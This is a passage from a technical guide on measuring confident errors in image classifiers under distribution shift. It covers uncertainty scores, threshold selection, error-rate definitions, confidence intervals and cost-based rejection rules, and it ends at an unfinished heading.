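Some confident "errors" come from the reference labels. Jaeger and colleagues looked at the three most confident errors under each kind of shift on CIFAR-100. For the unseen subtypes, some pictures showed both people and fish, which are both valid categories, so the classifier had named something in the picture. They did the same for BREEDS and found more cases among the ordinary test images, such as a bird in front of a monitor, a vehicle behind a fence and a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho.

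Three images per condition are far too few to estimate how common bad labels are, and one would expect to find them among the most confident errors. Still, bad labels matter more for measuring false certainty than accuracy, because a good classifier makes few confident errors, and a handful of doubtful labels can make up a large part of them.

Testers can spot some overlaps before testing. CIFAR-100 has two broad categories for vehicles, and Jaeger and colleagues left one out because images could belong to either. For the rest, a tester can ask two people to label a random sample of confident errors without showing them the classifier's answer or the original label. They should also label some confident predictions that match the reference. If they only review the errors, every correction will lower FC%, even though the reference may also be wrong where it agrees with the classifier.

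Collections with several human labels per image, such as ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, make this easier. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods for estimating uncertainty, using both collections as references. On ImageNet, the scores from nearly all the methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with how much the human labels varied, though ties in those labels make a correlation of 1 impossible. A tester therefore can't rely on the uncertainty score to pick out the ambiguous images.

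### Three scores to choose from

The simplest score is the confidence, which papers often call the maximum softmax probability or maximum softmax response. Predictive entropy uses the same softmax output, so it doesn't require running the model again.

With two labels, these scores put images in the same order. With more labels, the orders can differ sharply, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a ten-label classifier gives one image 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and another image 0.80 for "cat" with the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over the other nine labels. The second image looks much safer by confidence but less safe by entropy, which is 0.41 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.30 for the first image. The first image has lower entropy because the classifier has ruled out eight labels, even though it is nearly split between the other two.

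The third option is to average the probabilities over many runs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network each time. If half the runs give "ape" 0.95 and the other half give "bear" 0.95, the average is about 0.5 for each, so disagreement between runs lowers the confidence. The tester can then use either the highest average probability or the entropy of the averages to measure confidence. Fifty runs take roughly fifty times as much computing as one.

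Some researchers split the entropy of the averages into two parts. The average entropy of the single runs is meant to reflect ambiguity in the image, and the disagreement between runs is meant to reflect what the network hasn't learned. On ImageNet, however, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split. Jaeger and colleagues found no sign that the disagreement part does better when images shift, even though it seems suited to that case.

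### What FD-Shifts found

Jaeger and colleagues compared these scores with several more elaborate ones in a study they named FD-Shifts, where FD stands for "failure detection". They trained a convolutional network, such as a ResNet-50, and a ViT-B/16 on each of six collections: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, BREEDS, and the wildlife photographs and tissue slides from WILDS. They tested the classifiers on ordinary images and on whichever shifts the collection allowed, and usually averaged the results over five training runs.

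Their main measure is the accepted error rate averaged over every possible threshold, from accepting all images to accepting almost none. A lower value is better. The table gives this average for the convolutional networks, with the value for ordinary images before each arrow and the value for shifted images after it. The accuracy column is for the plain confidence version.

| Shift | Accuracy | Confidence | Entropy | Confidence averaged over 50 dropout runs |
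|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen subtypes (BREEDS) | 92.7% → 63.6% | 0.8% → 17.5% | 0.8% → 17.4% | 0.8% → 17.3% |
| New hospital (tissue slides) | 94.0% → 73.9% | 1.0% → 14.3% | 1.0% → 14.3% | 0.7% → 15.1% |
| New camera sites (wildlife) | 76.2% → 73.2% | 6.2% → 7.0% | 6.3% → 7.0% | 5.3% → 6.6% |
| Corruption (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% → 47.4% | 7.0% → 28.9% | 7.7% → 30.8% | 6.7% → 26.9% |

The choice of images matters far more than the choice of score. All three scores let through at least fourteen times as many errors when the tissue slides came from a different hospital, but none got much worse on the wildlife photographs.

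The main conclusion of FD-Shifts is that no published method beat softmax confidence, plain or averaged over dropout runs, across the whole range of shifts. Methods built to detect unusual images did better when the images were entirely unlike the training set, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. They mostly lost that advantage when the new classes resembled the old ones, and they did worse than confidence on corrupted images and new subtypes. The networks are old now, and the convolutional ones were small even then, so the exact figures are out of date, but newer scores still have to beat the same simple baseline.

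These error rates depend on how many labels are wrong and how well the score separates wrong labels from right ones. The second factor is called error ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For plain confidence, error ranking fell from 93.8% to 78.0% on the unseen BREEDS subtypes and from 89.2% to 71.2% at the new hospital, where the classifier also made more errors. At the new camera sites, it rose slightly, from 89.1% to 90.3%.

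Changing the confidence score can also mean changing the network. On the tissue slides, the dropout version of ViT-B/16 was a separate network, trained with a higher learning rate. Both versions were 99.6% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, where the dropout version had a slightly lower accepted error rate. At the new hospital, the dropout version was only 60.5% accurate, against 83.4% for the plain version. That gap is probably due more to the training than to averaging, and a tester could not have predicted it from the results on familiar slides. To compare scores fairly, the tester should compute them from the same trained network wherever possible.

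Rounding can also distort the ranking of images by confidence. In the standard 32-bit format, a two-label confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits passes about 17, and images that tie at 1 can no longer be ranked against each other. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of ViT-B/16's predictions on CIFAR-10. The network's error-ranking score was 85.9% in 32-bit format and 94.9% in 64-bit format, with no change to the network itself. Because no threshold can separate tied images, Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant before softmax.

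### A steady ranking under heavy corruption

Mucsányi and colleagues got more encouraging results on ImageNet-C. They started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for 50 more passes through ImageNet, and tested it on photographs with increasingly strong corruption. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest strength, but error ranking stayed almost constant for every method except a specialised detector of unusual images, which could not rank errors on ordinary photographs either.

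When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with another network, error ranking fell along with accuracy. FD-Shifts reports a smaller fall, from 93.7% to 86.5%, for the convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider variety of photographs may explain the difference, though they did not test this. They also found that the order of the methods differed substantially between the two collections on nine of thirteen tasks, so a score chosen on CIFAR-10 may not be the best choice for larger images.

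Their heading for the ImageNet result, that uncertainties are robust to distribution shifts, is too broad because they tested only artificial corruption. FD-Shifts found that error ranking got much worse for new subtypes and for images from a new hospital, and Su and colleagues found a similar drop for unseen ImageNet subtypes.

False certainty can also change while error ranking stays the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. At 78.5% accuracy, roughly what the plain network reached on clean photographs, FC% is 6.5% and about 8% of the accepted labels are wrong. If accuracy falls to 25% but error ranking and both acceptance rates stay the same, FC% rises to 22.5% and half of the accepted labels are wrong. The real outcome could be better, because corruption usually lowers confidence and a fixed threshold then accepts fewer images. Error ranking can't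 detect this effect because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Fixing the threshold on ordinary images

The tester should choose the threshold τ on validation data, which are labelled images from the familiar source that the network did not train on, and apply it unchanged to every shifted set, because an operator has to choose a threshold before the new scanner arrives. Tuning τ on the new scanner's images would only show how well the classifier could do if the operator already had the correct labels.

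The threshold τ can be chosen by workload or by error rate. If a hospital wants radiologists to review a tenth of its images, it can sort 1,000 validation images by confidence and put the threshold just above the 100th lowest score. If it wants to limit errors instead, it can choose the lowest threshold at which, for example, no more than 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. Neither method requires good calibration, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, because both use only the order of the scores.

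An error target needs some allowance for chance. If 45 of 900 accepted validation labels are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.6%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method builds this allowance in. The tester sets a target error rate r\* and a small probability δ, and the method finds the threshold with the highest coverage for which

P(accepted error rate > r\*) < δ

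Jaeger and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with a target of 15%. On ordinary test images, the accepted error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images the guarantee failed, as expected, because it holds only when later images come from the same source as the validation images. The amount by which the accepted error rate exceeds the target is itself a useful result.

Reporting several thresholds is fine if the tester chooses them in advance. Gharoun and colleagues, for instance, used entropy thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 in their calibration study. However, they split their training and test images at random from the same pool, so they did not test a shift in the images.

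### What an entropy threshold means

A confidence threshold of 0.9 is easy to read. An entropy threshold of 0.1 is not, and the calibration study's mistaken conversion of it to a confidence of about 0.93 is not a one-off. The same group gives 0.933 in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025). The entropy of two labels, in bits, is

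H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.933 the two terms are 0.093 and 0.261, so the entropy is about 0.35, more than three times the limit. At p = 0.987 they are 0.019 and 0.081, which add up to 0.1. The printed value, 0.933, solves −log₂ p = 0.1, so the error may come from leaving out the rest of the formula. An operator who trusted the printed value would expect the system to accept a label with 95% confidence, but the system would send that label for review.

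The base of the logarithm also matters. With two labels, an entropy limit of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.89 with base-2 logarithms but only 0.80 with natural logarithms. Dividing the entropy by log C removes this ambiguity because the base cancels out.

The 0-to-1 entropy scale causes another difficulty when there are many labels. If a classifier splits its probability evenly over k of its C labels, the entropy on this scale is log k / log C. With ten labels, an even two-way split scores 0.30 and an even three-way split scores 0.48, so both count as certain at τ = 0.5. With 100 labels, an even nine-way split also counts as certain, although the classifier's confidence in its chosen label is only 0.11.

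The next table extends this to uneven splits. Its figures come from solving the entropy formula, not from a published study. A prediction is always uncertain if its top class's probability is below the first number in a cell, and always certain if it is above the second. Between the two numbers, the outcome depends on how the rest of the probability is spread across the other classes.

| Number of labels | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
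|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.60 |

These are limits on what the rule allows, and a trained network may rarely produce the extreme cases. But on the 0-to-1 scale, a fixed threshold becomes looser as the number of labels grows. Both papers by Gharoun's group warn that a fixed threshold requires more confidence when there are more labels. That can be true of raw entropy, but the calibration study's experiments use the 0-to-1 scale.

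This affects any comparison between collections. The calibration study applies the same thresholds to tasks with 10, 20 and 100 labels. At τ = 0.5, the widest even split that falls below the threshold is three-way with 10 labels, four-way with 20 and nine-way with 100. Part of any difference in FC% between those tasks therefore comes from the threshold rule. To compare them, a tester can instead set τ separately for each task, so that the same share of ordinary validation images passes.

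## Counting confident errors: FC% and related rates

Once a tester has set the threshold and obtained the correct labels, every test image falls under TC, FU, FC or TU. The FC images are the confident errors. Their count means little until the tester divides it by a total, and researchers use three different totals.

| Rate | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| FC% | FC / N, where N is the number of images | Of all the images that arrive, how many get a wrong label that nobody checks? |
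| UFPR | FC / (FC + TU) | Of the classifier's wrong labels, how many escape review? |
| Accepted error rate | FC / (TC + FC) | Of the labels used without review, how many are wrong? |

In the brain-scan study, the system made 18 confident errors on 640 scans from the new camera, so FC% was 2.8%. Those 18 errors made up 47% of the 38 scans the system mislabelled (UFPR) and 2.9% of the 615 scans it left unflagged (the accepted error rate).

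Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when to use FC% and when to use the accepted error rate. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted needs the accepted error rate, because it is the chance that an accepted label is wrong. A hospital still deciding whether to install the system doesn't know which scans the system will accept, so it needs FC%, which covers every incoming scan. UFPR is most useful to people working on the uncertainty score, because it measures how well the score catches errors, however many there are.

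Papers use different names for these rates. Traub and colleagues call FC% "generalized risk" and the accepted error rate "selective risk", while *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calls FC% "accepted-error mass". *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* reports uncertainty sensitivity, TU / (TU + FC), which equals 1 − UFPR, so higher values are better.

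### FC% is a share of all predictions

In the tables of their calibration study, Gharoun and colleagues calculate FC% with a different denominator from the one their description implies. They describe FC% as the "proportion of incorrect predictions that are inappropriately flagged as certain", which most readers would take as a definition of UFPR. The difference shows in the row for CIFAR-10 with a network called BiT, a standard recalibration method (isotonic regression) and an entropy threshold of 0.5.

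| TC | FU | FC | TU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.344% | 5.973% | 4.253% | 4.430% | 100% |

The four figures add up to 100%, so each is a share of all predictions, and FC% is 4.25%. The wrong labels make up 4.253 + 4.430 = 8.683% of predictions, which gives a UFPR of 4.253 / 8.683 = 49.0%. The accepted labels make up 89.597%, which gives an accepted error rate of 4.75%. Someone relying on the verbal description would conclude that about 4% of this classifier's errors escape review, but about half do. Elsewhere in the paper, Gharoun and colleagues interpret an FC% of 23.1% as nearly a quarter of predictions, which matches their tables.

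FC% and UFPR are closely related. Multiplying and dividing FC / N by the number of wrong labels gives

FC% = FC / N = [(FC + TU) / N] × [FC / (FC + TU)] = error rate × UFPR

For the CIFAR-10 row, 8.683% × 49.0% = 4.25%. FC% therefore can't exceed the error rate, and it can rise because the classifier makes more errors, because a larger share of them escape review, or both. In the brain-scan study, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 5.9% with the new camera, and UFPR rose from 10% to 47%. Together, these increases account for the roughly fourteenfold rise in FC%.

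Applying the same method to the number of accepted labels gives FC% = coverage × accepted error rate. Since coverage is at most 100%, the accepted error rate is never lower than FC%. The two are close when the operator accepts nearly every label, as with the brain scans, and far apart when the operator accepts few.

### When the rates disagree

Here is an invented example with 10,000 images before a shift and 10,000 after it. The classifier and threshold stay the same.

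| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| TC | 8,500 | 5,600 |
| FU | 700 | 1,400 |
| FC | 300 | 900 |
| TU | 500 | 2,100 |
| Error rate | 8% | 30% |
| Coverage | 88% | 65% |
| UFPR | 37.5% | 30% |
| FC% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted error rate | 3.4% | 13.8% |

UFPR improves after the shift, because the score catches 70% of the errors, up from 62.5%. A paper that reported only UFPR could truthfully say that the score had held up well. But the classifier now makes 3,000 errors instead of 800, so the number of errors the score misses triples, from 300 to 900. The accepted error rate rises fourfold, because the number of accepted labels also falls, to 6,500.

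It's possible to separate the score's contribution from the classifier's by using odds. UTPR is the share of right labels that the score marks as certain, and

FC / TC = (wrong labels / right labels) × (UFPR / UTPR)

The left side is the odds that an accepted label is wrong. The right side is 0.087 × 0.406 = 0.035 before the shift and 0.429 × 0.375 = 0.161 after it. The first factor, the odds of an error before any review, rises almost fivefold, while the second, the score's UFPR / UTPR, improves slightly. A better score would help in this example, but the main problem is the classifier's accuracy on the new images.

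FC% can also mislead when read alone. Gharoun and colleagues compared isotonic regression with focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. These are their results for BiT on CIFAR-100 at an entropy threshold of 0.4. The coverage and accepted error rate are calculated from their TC and FC percentages.

| | FC% | UFPR | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
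|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 6.8% | 16.2% | 37.9% | 17.9% |
| Isotonic regression | 10.0% | 31.8% | 63.5% | 15.7% |

Labels that the focal-loss network marks as certain are more likely to be wrong, even though the network scores better on FC% and UFPR. Its FC% is low largely because it marks so few images as certain. A report should therefore give all four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

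### How much could be chance

All these rates come from a sample of images, so another sample would give different numbers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many social science journals for reporting classifier results without intervals, as if the true performance were known. Intervals matter even more for confident-error rates than for accuracy, because there are usually so few confident errors.

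The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, suits small counts. Suppose a tester finds k confident errors among n independent images. The 95% interval runs from p₁ to p₂, where

P(k or more errors, if the true rate is p₁) = 0.025

P(k or fewer errors, if the true rate is p₂) = 0.025

Rates below p₁ would rarely produce as many errors as the tester found, and rates above p₂ would rarely produce so few.

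The original brain-scan collection had 1 confident error in 490 scans, an FC% of 0.2%, with an exact interval of 0.005% to 1.13%. The interval for the new camera starts at 1.8%, so the rise in FC% is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on UFPR is weaker because its denominator is the number of errors. In the original collection, 1 of 10 errors went unflagged, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 44.5%. With the new camera, 18 of 38 went unflagged, which gives an interval of 31% to 64%. The system probably caught a smaller share of errors with the new camera, but the original collection's ten errors are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

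Many people learn a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. For 1 error in 490 scans, it gives an interval from −0.2% to 0.6%, which includes impossible rates and stops well short of the exact upper limit. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends the exact interval or the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval is easy to compute by hand:

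[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 0.04% to 1.15% for the same scans. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the simpler formula for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The 490 scans show that this limit is too low for confident errors. When errors are this rare, the formula's accuracy depends mostly on how many the tester finds, and a test with thousands of images may still contain only two or three.

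A test with no confident errors at all does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. If a classifier makes no confident errors on 3,000 test images, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still about 0.1%. A hospital network that reads a million images a year could therefore have about 1,000 confident errors a year. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 test images with no confident errors.

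The same calculation applies to UFPR, with the number of wrong labels as n. If a classifier makes 20 errors and the score flags all of them, the true UFPR could still be as high as 14%.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images calls for a paired method, because separate intervals for FC% ignore which errors the classifiers share. Suppose that on 1,000 images classifier A makes 30 confident errors and classifier B makes 20, and that 15 of the images are the same. The separate intervals overlap, at 2.0% to 4.3% for A and 1.2% to 3.1% for B. The paired method uses only the 20 images where the classifiers differ, 15 where only A is falsely certain and 5 where only B is. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* recommends for comparing two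 classifiers' decisions on one test set.

None of these calculations measures how much the results would change if the network were retrained. *ShiftGuard*, for instance, resamples its 10,000 test images 2,000 times to get intervals for its comparisons, but all its results come from one training run, so the intervals apply only to that network.

### Images from the same patient or camera

The formulas above assume that each image is an independent draw. Thirty scans of one patient are not independent, because they share the same anatomy and often the same implant or posture. If the classifier confidently mislabels one, it will probably mislabel several others.

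A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If each patient contributes m images, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images of the same patient, then n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 images from 100 patients, 30 each, with ρ = 0.2. They are worth about 440 independent images, so finding no confident errors allows a rate of roughly 0.7% instead of 0.1%. In the extreme case where all of a patient's images succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent observations and the limit is 3%.

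Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, warn that the variability in grouped data is easy to underestimate. They give intervals and tests that allow for the grouping, and show how to use a pilot study to plan how much data the main test needs. *Performance metrics in machine learning* uses a simpler method for a dataset with repeated segments from each participant. It draws whole participants at random, with replacement, recomputes the result 10,000 times, and takes the interval from the spread of those results. A tester could do the same with patients, keeping all of each patient's images together.

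This method fails when the test contains no confident errors, because every new draw also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. The tester can count patients instead. If none of 100 tested patients had a confident error, up to about 3% of all patients could still have one.

A shared camera causes a similar problem. In the brain-scan study, the interval of 1.8% to 4.4% for FC% applies only to further scans from the new camera. A thousand more scans would narrow the interval but give no information about a third camera. In the external set, FC% was 0.16%, far below that interval. Predicting FC% on cameras the hospital doesn't own yet requires testing several cameras and measuring how much the results differ.

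### Whether confident errors cluster

If confident errors gather in a small, recognisable part of the data, an operator can send that part for review and accept the rest with less risk. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, propose a way to measure this. They start by defining false certainty for a single prediction:

FC_τ(x) = 1 if the label for x is wrong and its confidence is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

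The average of this over a test set is FC%. They then rank all the predictions from most to least suspicious, take the top share α, and compute

Capture@α = (confident errors in the top α) / (all confident errors)

With α at 20%, a random ranking captures about 20% of the confident errors. A much higher figure means that the errors are concentrated and that the ranking can be used to find them.

Their rankings draw on the classifier's confidence, how well nearby training examples support the label, and how much the prediction changes when they blend an example slightly with its neighbours. They learn the weights of these signals from labelled validation data for one ranking and use fixed weights for others.

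Cenacchi and colleagues tested this on seven two-label datasets. All seven are tables of numbers and categories, such as census records and measurements from a physics experiment, and none contains images. They set the confidence threshold at 0.90 and averaged the results over four runs. The table compares the best of the new rankings with the best of six existing methods and with the range in which 95% of random selections fell.

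| Dataset | Capture@20%, new rankings | Capture@20%, existing methods | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72.8% | 10.8% | 13.2% to 27.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 74.0% | 21.2% | 12.1% to 28.5% |
| MiniBooNE | 66.9% | 31.4% | 15.3% to 24.9% |
| Nomao | 72.8% | 65.4% | 13.9% to 26.7% |
| Spambase | 43.7% | 46.8% | 11.8% to 28.8% |
| Phoneme | 33.3% | 51.1% | 9.1% to 33.3% |
| Magic Telescope | 22.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% to 31.6% |

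On Adult, the new ranking found 84 of about 117 confident errors, while the best existing method found 11. The effect is strong on the first four datasets and clear on Spambase, though an existing method did slightly better there. The new ranking did no better than chance on Magic Telescope, and Phoneme had too few confident errors to support a conclusion.

The strong results may have a less interesting explanation than the paper suggests. On Adult, Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE, a learned ranking that used only the confidence signals captured 80% of the confident errors on average, against 72% for the full version. With two labels, those signals are all functions of the confidence, so the ranking used nothing else. Predictions below 0.90 can't be confident errors by definition, and predictions near 1 are usually right, so most confident errors probably have confidence just above 0.90. A learned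 ranking can put that narrow band first, but sorting by confidence in either direction can't. If this is right, an operator could catch many of the same errors by raising the threshold. Cenacchi and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they acknowledge that confidence drives the results on these three datasets.

They also grouped similar predictions and looked at the groups that held the most confident errors, where they had expected weak support from the training data and unstable predictions. On the same three datasets, average support in those groups ranged from 0.926 to 0.950 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blending in neighbours changed the predicted probability by about 2 points or less. Those groups looked typical of the training data, much as images of unseen subtypes can look typical of the wrong category. This makes looking for odd inputs a less promising way to find confident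 errors. Applying these checks to images would first require deciding what counts as a neighbour and as a small change, which Cenacchi and colleagues leave for later work.

### Splitting the results by class and site

A tester can look for concentrations of confident errors without a ranking method by calculating the rates separately for groups that matter in practice. The three collections in the brain-scan study have 20 confident errors in 1,775 scans, an FC% of 1.1%. But 18 of the 20 came from the new camera, which supplied 36% of the scans. The pooled figure is less than half the FC% for that camera and about five times the FC% for the original collection.

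The pooled FC% also changes when the mix of sites changes. If FC% is 1% at one clinic and 6% at another, the pooled figure is 1.5% when the second clinic sends a tenth of the images and 3.5% when it sends half. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might think the classifier had got worse, even though its FC% at each clinic had not changed.

Classes can differ just as much. *ShiftGuard*'s network correctly labels 83.7% of the cat images in CIFAR-10 and 97.1% of the car images, the lowest and highest rates of any class. Each class has 1,000 test images, so cats and dogs make up a fifth of the images, but they account for 267 of about 708 errors, or 38%. Half of those 267 are cats labelled "dog" or dogs labelled "cat". If UFPR were the same for every class, FC% would be more than five times as high for cats as for cars. But UFPR may well differ between classes, so the tester should count the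 confident errors in each class directly.

An average hides confident errors most easily in rare classes. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of them from COVID-19 patients. The classifier confidently labels 10 of those 50 "normal" and makes no other confident errors. FC% is then 1% overall but 20% for COVID-19 patients, the people the test is meant to find.

Splitting by the correct class gives the risk for each kind of patient. A doctor who sees the label "normal" doesn't know the correct class, so they need the accepted error rate for that label. If the classifier accepted 880 "normal" labels in this example and 10 were wrong, that rate is 1.1%. A report that gave only this figure would leave out that one in five COVID-19 patients receives a confident "normal" label.

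Small groups have wide confidence intervals, which limits how finely a tester can split the results. If 3,000 images are divided evenly among ten classes at three sites, each combination has 100 images, and a combination with no confident errors could still have a true rate of 3%. Among 30 combinations, a few will probably look unusually good or bad by chance. It helps to choose the groups before testing and to print the counts beside the percentages. If a group stands out unexpectedly, the tester should collect new images from it and measure again before changing its threshold.

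## Weighing confident errors against lost usefulness

A classifier that marks every prediction as uncertain has an FC% of zero, but a person still has to look at every image. Real systems can come close to this. Gharoun and colleagues tested one uncalibrated network with an FC% of only 0.055%, but it accepted just 6.7% of its labels. Several measures are designed to combine confident errors and unnecessary reviews in one number. This requires choosing how many unnecessary reviews count as much as one confident error, and for most of these measures that choice isn't stated.

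### Uncertainty accuracy

Asgharnezhad and colleagues proposed uncertainty accuracy (UAcc) in *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*. It is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain:

UAcc = (TC + TU) / (TC + FU + FC + TU)

They expect a reliable model to have a high UAcc. But the formula is also a weighted average of two rates:

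UAcc = accuracy × UTPR + error rate × (1 − UFPR)

When a classifier is right 93% of the time, UAcc weights the score's performance on correct labels by 0.93 and its performance on errors by 0.07. The score can therefore miss most of the errors and still get a high UAcc.

One of Gharoun and colleagues' networks, CoAtNet with isotonic calibration, had a UAcc of 93.3% on CIFAR-10 at an entropy threshold of 0.6, yet it marked 74.5% of its errors as certain. If it had marked every label as certain, its UAcc would have equalled its accuracy of 93.2%, so the uncertainty score added less than 0.2 percentage points. Gharoun and colleagues recognise that UAcc is biased towards the majority and don't use it as their main measure.

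UAcc also gives equal credit for marking a right label as certain and marking a wrong label as uncertain. A classifier therefore maximises UAcc by accepting every label that is more likely right than wrong, even one with a 45% chance of being wrong. A well-calibrated classifier with two labels never has a confidence below 0.5, so it would get its best UAcc by sending nothing for review.

### UG-Mean

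UG-Mean gives the two rates equal standing, however many errors there are:

UG-Mean = √(UTPR × (1 − UFPR))

Because the formula multiplies the rates, a very low value of either one pulls the result down. The UG-Mean is zero for a classifier that flags everything, because its UTPR is zero, and for one that flags nothing, because its UFPR is 1. The network with the UAcc of 93.3% has a UG-Mean of only 0.50.

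Papers name these rates differently. Asgharnezhad and colleagues treat an uncertain error as the "positive" case, while Gharoun and colleagues treat a certain, correct label as the positive case. The first paper's "uncertainty sensitivity" therefore equals 1 − UFPR, and its "uncertainty specificity" is the second paper's UTPR. UG-Mean is the same under both conventions because it multiplies these two rates, but precision differs. Asgharnezhad and colleagues define it as TU / (TU + FU), the share of flagged labels that are wrong, whereas the other convention would make it TC / (TC + FC), the share of accepted labels that are right.

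A UG-Mean of 0.50 is also hard to interpret without the counts. Flagging predictions by coin toss would give a UTPR and a UFPR of 0.5, which also produces a UG-Mean of 0.50. But about 52% of the labels that the CoAtNet score flagged were wrong, compared with about 7% for a coin toss. Its UG-Mean was low because it flagged so few labels.

The more serious problem appears when the images change. In the earlier example with 10,000 images before a shift and 10,000 after it, UG-Mean barely moves:

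Before: √(0.924 × 0.625) = 0.760

After: √(0.800 × 0.700) = 0.748

UG-Mean doesn't reflect the threefold rise in confident errors, because UTPR is calculated only from the right labels and UFPR only from the wrong ones. UAcc does fall, from 90% to 77%.

The trade-off built into UG-Mean also changes with the data. For small changes in the counts, catching one more error offsets sending TC / TU more correct labels to review. That ratio is 17 before the shift (8,500 / 500) and less than 3 after it (5,600 / 2,100). In effect, UG-Mean gives each confident error less weight once errors are common, although the harm to a misdiagnosed patient is the same.

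### Chow's rule

The alternative is to state the price openly. Suppose a review costs R, a confident error costs E, and an accepted right label costs nothing. Suppose also that reviewers are always right. If a label has probability p of being right, the expected costs are

accepting: (1 − p) × E

reviewing: R

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × E < R, which rearranges to

p > 1 − R / E

This is Chow's rule. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace the theory to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. If a confident error is 20 times as bad as a review, the operator should accept only labels with a probability above 0.95. The cut-off rises to 0.99 if an error is 100 times as bad.

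The p in the rule is the real probability that the label is right. An operator who uses the classifier's confidence as p therefore needs it to be well calibrated, unlike one who chooses a threshold by workload or observed error rate. Suppose labels with 97% confidence are right only 80% of the time on images from a new camera. The operator would accept them under the 0.95 cut-off at an expected cost of 4 each, when reviewing each one would cost 1.

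Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a prediction is rejected because the image could plausibly have more than one label, from novelty rejection, where it is rejected because the training data contain little or nothing like the image. Softmax confidence is better suited to ambiguity rejection. If the ape-and-bear classifier is shown a meerkat, the true p is zero, so the rule calls for a review, but the operator sees a confidence of at least 0.5.

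### The cost per image

Once a test has produced the four counts, the average cost doesn't depend on calibration at all:

cost per image = [R × (FU + TU) + E × FC] / N

With R = 1 and E = 20, the 10,000-image example gives

Before: (1,200 + 20 × 300) / 10,000 = 0.72

After: (3,500 + 20 × 900) / 10,000 = 2.15

Without the classifier, reviewing every image would cost 1.00 per image. Using the classifier lowers that cost by 28% before the shift but more than doubles it after the shift, although its UG-Mean falls by about 0.01.

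The same sum can compare thresholds. The next table applies it, with E = 20, to CoAtNet with isotonic calibration on CIFAR-10, using the counts that Gharoun and colleagues report.

| Entropy threshold | FC% | UAcc | UG-Mean | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 83.2% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 88.1% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 91.1% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 92.7% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
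| 0.6 | 5.1% | 93.3% | 0.50 | 1.05 |

UAcc and cost both rise down the table. At the threshold with the best UAcc, this operator would do slightly better to switch the classifier off and review every image. UG-Mean is best at the cheapest of the five thresholds here, but it would be best at the same threshold for an operator with very different costs. If a confident error cost only twice as much as a review, the cheapest threshold would be 0.6, at 0.14 per image.

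For a fixed set of predicted labels, ranking thresholds by UAcc always gives the same order as ranking them by cost with E = 2R. Anyone who tunes a threshold to maximise UAcc is therefore treating a confident error as only twice as bad as a review.

### Who sets the costs

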